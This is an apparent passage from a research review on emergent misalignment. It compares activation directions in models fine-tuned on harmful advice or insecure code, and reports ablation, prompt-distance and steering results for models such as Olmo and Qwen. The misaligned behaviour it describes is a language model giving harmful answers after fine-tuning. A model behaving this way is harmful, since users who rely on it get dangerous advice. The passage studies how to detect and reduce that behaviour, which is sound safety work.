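In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations) end up with nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues noticed that all three datasets consist of people asking for advice, and tried other formats.

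| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice, aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

They also ran an ablation test on Olmo after training on medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. This is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction that works in every model. The size of the rise is harder to explain, since the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Ablation sets the component along the insecure-code direction to zero, which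 may be an unusual value for it, as zero was in Marshall and colleagues' recurrent network. Ablating a random direction would help show whether the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction.

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the answers to more distant prompts were less evil after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This correlation was computed on averages of up to 20 prompts and at the best layer, so it would be weaker for individual prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict which prompts will produce misaligned answers.

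Li and colleagues take the distance effect as evidence against an evil persona, because models that were merely told to be evil showed no such trend (their average correlation was −0.08). But the correlations ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's correlation was the same as after fine-tuning, so the argument works for only some models.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues had already found that the insecure-code model differed most from the others in its active features and its behaviour. A representation of a bad character may exist before training, as Nadaf's experiments indicate, while the format of the data determines how much training uses it and what else training changes. A direction extracted from a model trained on code may also partly represent writing code.

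### How traits differ from refusal

A refusal usually begins with one of a few phrases, so researchers can measure it at a single token before the model starts its reply. Malicious replies have no standard opening, so a judge has to read the whole reply. Researchers average activations over the reply's tokens, and these activations already depend on what the model has written so far. A high component along the "evil" direction halfway through a reply could therefore be a cause of what the model writes next or an effect of what it has already written. Steering and Nadaf's use of identical texts help to distinguish these possibilities, but most trait directions come from averages over different texts.

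The difference also affects how training could produce a direction. Labunets traces the concentration of refusal to its shared opening word, and *MetaSteer* (2026) similarly describes DPO as pushing the final activation along the difference between the output vectors of the better and worse tokens. In medical and financial advice, the relevant tokens change from sentence to sentence, so a shared opening can't explain why training on these two kinds of advice gives such similar directions. A more likely reason is that the model already had a representation of character.

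The causal results are also generally weaker for traits than for refusal. Ablating one direction stops most refusals in many chat models. Nadaf's edit after training used a whole subspace and removed about a third of the misalignment, while Li and colleagues' ablation in Olmo removed about 70% of a much smaller amount of misalignment. Swapping the sycophancy component in Qwen removed 30% of an instruction's effect. These tests differ too much to rank exactly, but they suggest that a single direction is often enough to produce a trait and less often accounts for all of it.

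Steering along one trait can also compensate for a change in another. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice made 40.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers misaligned. Steering with an honesty vector taken from the original model reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The vector was not built to represent finance or malice, so reducing bad behaviour by steering along a trait direction is weak evidence that the behaviour came from that trait.
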